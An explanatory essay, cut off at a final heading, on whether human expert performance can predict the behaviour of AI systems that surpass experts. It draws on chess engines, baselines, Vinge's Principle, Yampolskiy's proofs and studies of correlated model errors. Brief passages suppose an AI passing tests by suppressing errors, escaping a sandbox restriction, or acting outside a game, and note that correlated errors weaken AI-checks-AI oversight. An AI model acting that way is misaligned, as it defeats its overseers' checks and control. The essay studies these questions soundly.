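# Can the behaviour of AI systems that surpass human experts be predicted from human expert performance?

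## What it means to predict a machine from human experts

Forecasts of what an AI system will do usually start from what skilled people do. Researchers compare a system's score with specialists' scores on the same test, or rate a task by the hours a skilled person needs for it. An engineer who wonders what a system will try next tends to ask what a good engineer would try. This approach is natural while the system is no better than the specialists. It is less clear whether it still works once the system surpasses all of them, and the answer depends largely on what one is trying to predict.

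Chess shows the difficulty, since programs passed the best human players long ago. In February 2025 the podcaster Joe Rogan asked Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, whether he could beat his phone. "No, no chance," Carlsen replied, according to Onmanorama's *World No. 1 Magnus Carlsen cannot beat his smartphone in chess* (2025). So a master playing a strong program more or less knows the result before the game starts.

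Grandmasters can easily predict the result of a match against AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, but its individual moves are harder to predict. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) showed four leading grandmasters positions that AlphaZero had analysed and asked how they would continue. The grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move in 0, 25, 33 and 38 per cent of the positions. After studying its analysis, they chose its move in between 42 and 58 per cent of new positions built on the same ideas. They would probably do better in an ordinary game, because the researchers had picked positions where AlphaZero's ideas departed from human play. The percentages are also rough, since each grandmaster saw only twelve to sixteen positions at a time.

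Their confidence about the result also has limits, because it is based on the game as people normally play it. For decades chess players assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any program in a slow game. In November 2025 seventeen strong players tested this in Jerusalem against a version of the engine Leela Chess Zero that started without a rook. The engine won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 while playing at blitz speed, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). In a later blitz challenge the engine gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that of all the masters and grandmasters who tried, only Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

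### Measure, model and forecaster

The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura also played a blitz match against the engine, which started without one of its rooks. He had lost an earlier match 14 to 2 when it started without a knight. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost again, 9.5 to 4.5, and was surprised that the larger handicap had not made more of a difference.

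That match used Nakamura's expertise in three ways. His results measured the engine's strength, his moves provided a sample of very strong human play to compare with the engine's choices, and his expectation was a forecast. The measurement was good even though the forecast was poor, because these are different uses of an expert and one can fail without the others failing.

When experts serve as a *measure*, the relevant facts are how often they succeed, how good their work is and how long it takes them. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same task that an AI system gets. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, has an unusually careful baseline. It recruited 24 researchers with experience in the relevant fields and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same computing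 budget, time limit and coding assistant as the AI systems, and the best human attempt became the baseline for that task.

Someone who uses experts as a *model* predicts that the machine will do what an expert would do. For example, they expect a system to check the input first because a good engineer would. This requires a much closer similarity between expert and machine than a baseline comparison does. Two agents can succeed equally often using quite different methods, so even a careful baseline is no evidence that they use the same one.

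Experts can also serve as *forecasters* of what machines will do. The relevant expertise may then be in AI rather than in the task, and AI experts can disagree widely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) described a 1992 workshop on building a machine that thinks. Most participants thought computer hardware would match the human brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power, while another suspected that hardware might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

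### What there is to predict

Suppose a payroll program crashes whenever an employee's name contains an accent. The company gives the fault to an AI system, together with a set of automatic tests that the repaired program has to pass. (This is a modest job by current standards. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list among recent results an AI run that found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel.) Somebody who wants to say beforehand what will happen can aim at any of four things, from coarse to fine:

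1. **Success.** Will the program pass the tests?
2. **Result.** What will the program be like afterwards? Perhaps it prints "Zoë" correctly. Perhaps it no longer crashes because it now prints "Zoe", which the tests may or may not catch.
3. **Method.** Will the system convert names where they enter the program, swap out an old text-handling library, or wrap the faulty line in a command to ignore errors?
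4. **Exact action.** Which characters will it change, in which file, and in what order?

Outcome prediction, which covers the first two, means saying in advance what an agent's choices will lead to. Action prediction, the fourth, means naming the specific choice. Method, the third, falls between them and is easy to overlook, but it is often what employers or regulators most want to know.

Prediction generally gets harder further down the list because there are more possibilities. The tests can only pass or fail, but hundreds of different edits would fix the same crash. Two good engineers who agree on the cause of the fault and on the right fix will still write different lines, so failing to predict a machine's exact edit does not by itself show that the machine has gone beyond human understanding. One would have to know how well the engineers predict each other. Vinge's Principle, the claim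 that a less capable agent cannot predict the exact choices of a more capable one, concerns only the last item on the list.

A correct fine prediction also does not always make the coarse ones possible. If someone predicts the edit, the company can apply it to a copy of the program and run the tests within the hour. But a chess player who correctly predicts the engine's next move may have no idea why it is good or where it leads.

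A human baseline mostly provides evidence about the first item, and about the second to the extent that the scoring measures quality. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with people across ten mental faculties, focusing on what a system can accomplish rather than how. It adds that speed needs its own measurement, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. It also separates what a system can do from what it will tend to do, which includes its usual problem-solving strategies and its willingness to take risks. A payroll department could know that a system matches its engineers' success rate and still not know which of the three methods to expect.

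### Better than whom, and at what

"Human level" means little unless we specify the task and the people. In the payroll case, the average adult cannot repair the program, so a system that succeeds one time in fifty beats the average person. A typical programmer might need an afternoon, and the person who wrote the text-handling library might need five minutes. A whole team reviewing each other's work would catch mistakes that any one member would miss. The same system could therefore be better than the average adult and worse than the team.

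Published standards differ about as widely. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word superintelligence for a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. They have in mind groups of tens of thousands of specialists working together on one problem for ten years, with the technology of 2010. They fix the date because people with better tools do better work, so the standard would otherwise keep rising.

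Many reports are vaguer than this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests of image understanding and found that 52 gave no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 stated a time limit for the people it tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, lists the number of people tested and their qualifications as the minimum to report, because readers cannot otherwise tell what kind of "expert" a claim refers to.

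The same system can be rated differently on the same scale. Morris and colleagues define six levels of AI performance, starting at no AI. The top three are "expert" (at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as a virtuoso. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) uses the same levels but rates AlphaGo superhuman, though only at Go. It also describes the thresholds as shares of "people" rather than of skilled adults, which greatly lowers the middle levels for any task that most people never learn.

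*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes from problems like these that "human" is an ill-defined standard, with no agreed set of tasks and no fixed limits on time or tools. That seems right about "human-level intelligence" as a general label, but the objection is much weaker against a claim that specifies the task, the people and their working conditions. Here, a system is human-level if it performs a stated task as well as a stated group does, and superhuman if it performs a stated task better than the best human experts. Neither term implies anything about other tasks. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses "supercompetent" for a system that meets the far stronger condition of outperforming every person in every productive field.

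The restriction to one task matters because a system can surpass experts on one task and fall well short of them on another. Ngo (2025), in *Magnus Carlsen, world's number one chess player, defeats ChatGPT in chess match*, reported that Carlsen beat ChatGPT in 53 moves without losing a piece, five months after conceding that he had no chance against his phone. Meanwhile, general-purpose models were overtaking specialists elsewhere. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite a set of doctoral-level science questions on which experts in the field average about 70 per cent and leading models scored 85 to 88. They also cite evaluations of AI agents in which the best systems reached only 50 to 70 per cent of human performance. Absolute scores date quickly, but this unevenness has lasted longer. *Using profiles of cognitive capability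 to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that the systems it tested differed in overall level but had broadly similar profiles, strong in language and factual memory and weak in planning actions.

In people, skills tend to occur together. Someone who can answer doctoral questions in chemistry can nearly always plan a week's work, and employers rely on this when they hire based on a degree. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that the same inference misleads people about AI, because the processes that link these skills in humans are partly missing from AI systems. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI assistance improved the work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked much the same.

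Something similar can happen within a single task. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) asks what to conclude about a chess program that defeats a world champion and then loses to an amateur. The Jerusalem games include a mild real example, in which the engine did better against the titled players than against the field as a whole, relative to its opponents' strength. Its settings treat the opponent as strong enough to keep the game level, so it often allows an early draw by repetition. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on and lose.

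### Learning from people and learning from results

How well human experts can be used to predict an AI system's behaviour depends partly on how developers train it. In imitation learning, developers record the choices people made in various situations and train the system to give those choices a high probability. Training increases the sum $\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid s_i)$, where $s_i$ is a situation and $a_i$ is the choice recorded for it. For program repair, the records would be past bugs and the edits engineers made to fix them. A system trained this way learns to predict what engineers would do, so engineers should be a fair guide to its behaviour, though it blends many of them, including some bad ones. The first stage of training a large language model is this kind of imitation, using human writing.

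In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, a scoring rule turns the results into a number, and training makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely. Training aims to maximise the expected reward, which contains no term for what a human would do. If a software repair system gets 1 when all the tests pass and 0 when they don't, an edit that no engineer would write can earn as much as the standard fix. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no penalty for taking a long time to win. Schut and colleagues note that it sometimes picks a slow strategic win where a human would simplify and finish the game. A person could have guessed at that trait from the reward, but not from studying grandmasters.

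Systems trained on results can still share some concepts with human experts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be recovered from the program's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. Presumably the game itself makes those concepts useful to anyone who plays it well. Many current language models were trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement, so how much each kind of training shapes their behaviour depends on the particular system.

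### Vinge's story

The worry that prediction from human ability must fail at some point is older than any of these programs, and it began as a problem for writers. In 1966 Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about artificially amplified intelligence. The natural sequel was about the first amplified human, but he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can say that a character is cleverer than the author, but the author still has to think of every clever thing the character does. In the terms above, Campbell was saying that a human being cannot serve as the model.

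Vinge turned this into a claim about the future. In the Lightspeed interview *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled telling an AI conference in 1982 that events after the arrival of superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". Vinge said that Mark Twain, brought to the present, would understand the modern world within a day or two, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish. His 1993 essay, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, calls the arrival of such intelligence "a point where our models must be discarded". Robin Hanson collected a 1998 critical debate about the essay in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

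Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running very fast. Experts would remain an excellent model of such a machine, which would repair a payroll program just as a good engineer would, but in a second instead of an afternoon. "Strong superhumanity" is something more than speed, though Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever add up to a human insight. A success rate alone would not distinguish the two kinds, since a very fast copy of a good engineer and a system with methods unknown to any engineer could both repair every program in a test.

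## The view that expert performance is a sound guide up to human level

A company that asks an AI system to fix its crashing payroll program already knows a good deal about the job. Engineers have fixed similar crashes, so the job can be done. They review each other's repairs, so there is a standard for judging them. They have also recorded a huge number of repairs, which developers use to train AI systems. It would be odd if a system trained on those records did the job in a way no engineer would recognise.

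The main argument for using experts as a guide is that their performance shows what is possible. If nobody has ever managed a task, a forecaster who sees AI systems fail at it cannot tell whether the systems are too weak or the task is impossible. If an engineer finishes it in an afternoon, the forecaster knows that the task can be done, and that an afternoon and the information on the engineer's screen are enough to do it. Careful versions of the view stop at human level because nobody can provide this kind of evidence for tasks beyond the best human's ability.

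Some experiments support the claim that models resemble people. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and language models answered short problems about everyday causes, in which changing a single word changed the right answer. Both did well on a version in which some soup gets warmer, and badly on one in which the soup is on the table and gets colder. The human participants were not experts, and much of the similarity was in the mistakes both groups made. Still, it would be a strange coincidence for the same words to cause errors in both groups if the models reached their answers in a wholly unrelated way.

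### Milestones set by the best engineers

Forecasters also use experts to define what they are forecasting. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about a fictional AI company, has the "superhuman coder" as one of its main milestones. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, defines this system by comparison with the company's best engineer. It must be able to do any coding task in AI research that this engineer can do, including tasks in other researchers' specialities, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5 per cent of its computing power. A company with 100 engineers could therefore run 3,000 copies, together doing as much coding as 90,000 excellent engineers. The definition does not cover deciding which experiments are worth running.

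Despite the name, this is close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running very fast. The definition requires only what excellent engineers could do with enough time, so experts should still be a good guide.

The intermediate steps are also defined by human performance. Lifland and Jurkovic start from RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks that people have attempted for up to eight hours. They treat a score of 1.5 as the point beyond which the test can't measure further progress, because it beats about 95 per cent of the human attempts and is roughly what they think the best person would average. They then list what such a system would still need to match a working engineer, such as the ability to cope with very large programs, work without ready-made tests, and handle several projects that depend on each other. They estimate how many months of progress it would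 take to close each gap.

A milestone defined by human ability is still hard to date. The two forecasters had to estimate how long a task a system must be able to finish to qualify, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. Lifland's was six months for real work timed on the best people, but ten years for test tasks timed in the usual way, with an 80 per cent interval from one month to 1,200 years. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, a critique of the forecast, raises the same difficulty, noting that the people who set the times for the test tasks were "competent" but far less skilled than the best engineer at a leading laboratory. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

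In their scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues call predicting what happens beyond human level an "impossible task". They compare it to predicting how a third world war would go, but say it departs even further from past cases. Even so, they still grade their fictional systems in human terms. Agent-2, for example, is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but only as good as the company's 25th-percentile scientist at deciding what to study. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their medians were somewhat later.

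*My AI Opinions*, an essay by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggests that progress could slow at human level because limits on training data make it easier to improve within the human range than to go beyond it. But the essay also notes that in chess and Go, only a few years passed between programs first beating professionals and programs beating everyone.

### How a student of experts can beat them all

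If a system learns only by copying experts, it seems that it should end up about as good as they are, and perhaps no better than the average one. Voting shows why this is wrong. Suppose three engineers each answer a yes-or-no question about a program, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

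So the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time, although no engineer is right more than 70 per cent of the time. This gain depends on the engineers making their mistakes independently. If they all learned from the same faulty manual and get the same questions wrong, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. The gain also depends on the engineers being right more than half the time. With three people who are each right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time.

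A single model can reproduce the result of this vote. When training works well, the probability the model gives to an answer equals the share of experts who gave it. If two engineers said yes and one said no, the model gives yes a probability of two thirds. A setting called temperature controls how the model selects an answer from these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, and over many questions it is right 70 per cent of the time, like the engineers. Near 0, it almost always gives the most likely answer, which is the majority's, and is right 78.4 per cent of the time.

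Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a general version of this. If every expert is equally likely to have supplied each example, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 has an expected score equal to the average of the experts' scores,

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i),$$

where $R(f_i)$ is the score of expert $i$. An average cannot exceed the highest number in it, so in this setting a low temperature is necessary.

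They then tried it on chess. From a database of about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023, they kept only games between players below a chosen rating and trained small models to predict how the game records continue. The models were given no board, rules or player ratings. Each played 300 games against the engine Stockfish at three strengths. With the sampling temperature close to 0, the models trained on players rated at most 1000 and at most 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players.

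The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may make sensible moves for most of a game and then blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move stays the most popular one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is something like a 1500-rated player with random mistakes added, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. In line with this, they found less variety in the moves of higher-rated groups, though they could only compare positions that many players had reached, which excludes most of the middle game.

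None of these players was an expert in the ordinary sense, and a rating of 1500 is far below master strength. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. That is reassuring for anyone trying to predict such a model, because the move it ranks highest is usually one that many players would make. A poll of players should therefore predict its move better than any single player could.

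A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes two further routes, one of which fits the view less well. The researchers trained a language model on statements by simulated experts about fictional people and places. When 100 experts each knew only 20 per cent of the facts but made different mistakes, the model got more than 80 per cent right. This is the voting effect again, and it works even with such poor experts because there are many possible wrong answers, so their mistakes rarely coincide. A model can also do well by *selection*, if the experts who write most about a subject are the ones who know it. A lawyer writes more about law than a cryptographer does, so a model that imitates whoever usually writes about law will imitate the lawyer.

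The third route is *generalisation*. Suppose one engineer has written that an old text library mishandles accents, and another that the payroll program uses this library. A system that has learned from both may work out why the program crashes, although neither engineer could. Abreu and colleagues recreated this situation with questions that required one fact from each of two experts. Either engineer could easily follow the explanation, so experts can still check the result. But no single person in the training data is a good model of the system.

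### Equal scores and different mistakes

The evidence so far has mostly been about how well systems do, but knowing that a system matches an expert's score is not enough to predict which cases it will get wrong. Two graders can each mark 90 of 100 exam papers correctly and still disagree on as many as 20 of them, if they make their mistakes on different papers. Burden adds that a test that works for people may not work for machines. A dog would score nothing on a written intelligence test, partly because it cannot read, so its score would be a poor measure of its intelligence.

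A statistic called error consistency measures how far two graders' mistakes coincide. It counts them as agreeing on a paper when both are right or both are wrong, and compares this with the agreement one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

For two independent graders who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the expected agreement is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. The result then depends on how many mistakes they share:

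| Mistakes in common | Papers they disagree on | Observed agreement | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 18 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

Two graders who agree on 82 papers sound rather alike, but their mistakes coincide no more often than chance would produce.

Most comparisons of this kind between machines and people involve recognising pictures. *LAION-C* (2025), a test using distorted images, found consistency values between 0.15 and 0.45 for vision models compared with people. To interpret these values, we need to know how consistently people make mistakes on the same pictures as each other. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) used data on ten observers who named objects from their silhouettes, and took the average consistency between pairs of observers as the human level. Of the 45 models tested, 34 were more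 accurate than the observers, but only four of these also reached the human level of consistency. The other 30 had a median of 78 per cent of that level.

$\kappa$ clearly becomes less informative beyond human level, where one would most like to use it. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that as a model's accuracy approaches 100 per cent, its error consistency with people has to approach 0. Suppose one grader marks 99 of 100 exam papers correctly and another marks 90 correctly. The agreement expected by chance is 0.892. Even if the better grader's only mistake is one that the other also made, they agree on 91 papers, and $\kappa$ is only 0.17. A low value for a nearly perfect system may therefore mean only that it has few mistakes left to compare. Athreya and Malladi argue that their own result is not an artefact of this kind.

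It also doesn't account for what the mistakes are. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule connecting them and applies it to a new grid. People and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 would mean that the puzzles had the same order of difficulty for both. The models' success rates correlated with each other at 0.49 to 0.82, but the upper part of that range means less than it seems to, because three of the four systems were the same model given different amounts of time to reason.

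The kinds of mistake people and models made were much more alike. For about half of the wrong answers, LeGris and colleagues found a short program that produces the same wrong grid, and examined what the program did. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most common human mistake matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. Both people and models often relied on the wrong feature, as in this puzzle, or settled on a rule that was too simple.

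LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human mistakes from machine ones. The classifiers did moderately well on systems that solved fewer puzzles than people, but were not reliably better than guessing on the two systems that solved more. The comparison covers only 56 puzzles, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if systems became less like people as soon as they outperformed the average person.

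These results allow two replies to the objection about equal scores. First, human experts also differ from one another, so a machine need not fail exactly where a given expert does. It only has to resemble experts as closely as they resemble each other, and a few systems do on some tasks. Second, many decisions need only a success rate. A payroll department that tests every repair before using it has little reason to care whether its engineers would have failed on the same ones. If it wants the engineers to catch the machine's mistakes by reading its work, a low $\kappa$ is even preferable, because people are more likely to spot errors they would not have made themselves.

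These replies support using experts to measure AI systems more than using them to predict how the systems will behave. A department that needs to know in advance which repairs will go wrong may learn less from asking its engineers than from trying another AI system, because models' mistakes overlap heavily. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on a large set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

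Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models. They avoided a flaw in $\kappa$, which counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Their measure keeps the same formula but defines observed agreement as the probability that two models would choose the same option,

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o),$$

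where $D$ is the set of questions and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the models give to option $o$ on question $x$. On this measure, models from different developers made more similar mistakes the more capable they were. Goel and colleagues worry about this because developers increasingly use AI systems to check each other, and a checker with the same blind spots will miss the same errors.

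Later studies also found that models from different companies make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three such models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested automated fact-checking and found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model shared more errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did.

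This also limits how much voting can improve the accuracy of AI systems. The three engineers gained 8.4 points because their mistakes were independent, but AI systems' mistakes usually are not. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 4,928 mixed teams of models on rough numerical estimates, and none did significantly better than the best team made up of a single model. Careful selection helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose teams of five models that wrote in structurally different ways. These teams gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable teams.

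### Predicting experts can be harder than being one

The idea of learning from experts can also mislead people into thinking that the learning stops at the experts' level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes, and one line reads "8633, 89, 97". The writer only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a system predicting what follows 8633 must find its factors, which is harder. For large primes it is so much harder that Yudkowsky did not expect language models to manage it.

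Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental findings that the researchers may not have been able to predict. A writer may have spent days on a paragraph that the model has to predict one word at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each word. When experts make mistakes, training rewards a system for predicting which mistake a particular expert will make. Yudkowsky compares this to an actress who plays a real person so well that she makes the same errors on stage. Her performance doesn't show that she is as error-prone herself.

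A system that predicts text as well as a human could still improve its score, and training would keep pushing it to do so. Yudkowsky went further and called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Commenters on the essay disputed this, and one objected that it compares a task with a level of performance. Predicting all the text on the internet perfectly is beyond any human, but so is doing many ordinary human tasks perfectly. The difficulty of getting a perfect score is weak evidence of what score a given system will reach. This criticism does not undermine the more modest conclusion that nothing in the training task itself limits a system to human level.

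That conclusion rules out a hard ceiling at human level, but most people who use experts as a guide do not rely on one. The analogy with the actress partly supports their view. If someone asks a system trained purely on prediction to write what a good engineer would write, it should produce something an engineer would plausibly write, whatever else it can do. An engineer's work could then be a good guide to the system's output while being a poor measure of its capabilities.

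How long this lasts depends on what else developers do to the system. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay said that by 2024 the abilities of a system trained only to predict human text had become an academic question, because developers were also using machine-generated examples and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning does not need human examples. AlphaGo Zero used it to become stronger than any human Go player without learning from human games.

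## The view that a more capable agent's decisions cannot be anticipated

Because there was no strong reason to expect AlphaGo Zero to play like a human, a professional who wanted to guess its next move could only look for the best one, and the program was better at finding it. According to Vinge's Principle, this difficulty extends to any complex domain, so a less capable agent cannot predict a more capable agent's exact choices.

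The usual illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, gives the argument in a few lines. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Suppose you can name Deep Blue's move in advance in every position it might face.
2. You can then sit down at a board yourself, ask in each position what Deep Blue would play, and play that.
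3. Your moves will be the same as Deep Blue's, so your results will be as good.
4. But you are a weaker player than Deep Blue. So there must be positions in which you can't name its move.

By writing a program that played chess better than they did, Deep Blue's programmers likewise lost the ability to predict where it would move.

The argument shows only that you can't predict every move of a machine that plays better than you. Let $\pi(s)$ be the machine's move in position $s$ and $g(s)$ your prediction. If $g(s) = \pi(s)$ in every position, then anyone who plays $g$ does as well as the machine. So if you can't do as well, $g(s) \neq \pi(s)$ in at least one position. The argument doesn't establish whether your predictions are wrong in one position in a thousand or in nine out of ten.

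Predicting a chess player's moves exactly is also harder than playing as well as that player, just as predicting a text can be harder than writing it. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that he would have to predict his opponent's errors as well as the good moves, which would be a problem in psychology rather than chess.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, extended the argument from chess to everything a superintelligent system might decide. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same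 decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the definition and the proof unchanged.

Being able to predict a system's decisions shows that a person is as smart as the system only if the person can predict all of them unaided. Predicting half of them isn't enough to match the system's performance, and someone who predicts them all by running a copy of the system is no smarter than before, just as a child with a calculator can say what another calculator will show without being good at arithmetic. The title under which the paper was later published, as listed in the references of *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), is more precise about the first condition, with the words "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent".

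Yampolskiy concedes that unpredictability does not rule out better-than-random prediction, but only limits how accurate it can be. His proof does not establish where that limit lies. He suggests as a "simple heuristic" that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent, but he does not derive this from the proof, and it fails in easy cases, so how often strong players can predict an engine's move has to be measured.

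He also concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This conclusion requires the further premise that a system is safe only if someone can predict each of its actions. The company with the faulty payroll program could give the AI system a copy of the program and no access to the bank. The company would not know which lines the system would change, but it would have good reason to think that no wages would go out while the system worked. The system might find a way around the restriction, but judging that risk means asking whether one kind of action is possible, which may be much easier than predicting every edit.

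### Predictions that remain possible

According to Arbital's entry, Vinge's Principle applies only when the domain is too complicated for perfect play and the predictor works without machine aid.

A reader of the entry questioned the second condition, asking whether a person could work through all of Deep Blue's computations on paper and arrive at its exact move. This is possible in principle, but if a program examines 100 million positions a second and a person examines one, the person needs more than three years to reproduce one second of the program's work. A second computer can do it at once. The payroll company can similarly let the AI system repair a copy of the program, then read the edit before applying it to the real one. This could be called observation rather than prediction, but the company learns what the system chose before the choice affects anybody's pay. The company has to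 make sure the trial resembles the real case closely enough, and a second run may go differently because many AI systems choose their outputs partly at random.

The condition about perfect play excludes games like noughts and crosses. People can learn to play it perfectly, so even a perfect machine can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategy. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* cautions that this is true only while the machine is confined to the game. A machine that could get onto the internet would have options beyond choosing a square, such as paying a bystander to punch its opponent.

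Even in chess, a weak player can predict some of a champion's moves. Yudkowsky, who plays about two games a year, expects Kasparov to open with the king's pawn more often than with the king's knight's pawn, and not to make a move that allows checkmate on the next turn. He is less sure that Kasparov won't leave his queen where it can be taken, because Kasparov might have a good reason to sacrifice it. If a player is in check and has only one legal reply, anyone who knows the rules can predict it. Skill sometimes makes prediction easier, since a beginner might overlook a checkmate in one move but Deep Blue would not.

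A player can also be much better than you while mostly making the moves you expect. Suppose a program chooses the same move as you in 39 positions out of 40, and in the other it avoids a blunder that would have cost you the game. It will win many games that you would lose, even though you could have predicted nearly all its moves. The small models trained on Lichess games improved in much the same way.

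Predicting a whole game is far harder than predicting a move. Suppose you are right about each move 90 per cent of the time and your errors are independent. The probability that you name 40 moves in a row is

$$0.9^{40} \approx 0.015,$$

or about one game in 68, even though you get 36 of the 40 right on average. For an even chance of naming all 40, you would need to be right about 98.3 per cent of the time. The assumption of independence makes a big difference here. Errors probably cluster in complicated positions, and if they all fell in one game out of ten, you could be right about every move in the other nine with the same overall accuracy. Still, someone who needs to know an agent's entire plan is usually in a much worse position than someone who needs to know its next step.

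Vinge's Principle also concerns only what people can predict before they see a decision. Many good decisions are hard to find but easy to check, as in the factoring example. An engineer who would never have thought of an edit may see at once why it works. The grandmasters who improved after studying AlphaZero's analysis must have understood some of what they had not foreseen.

### RandomBlue

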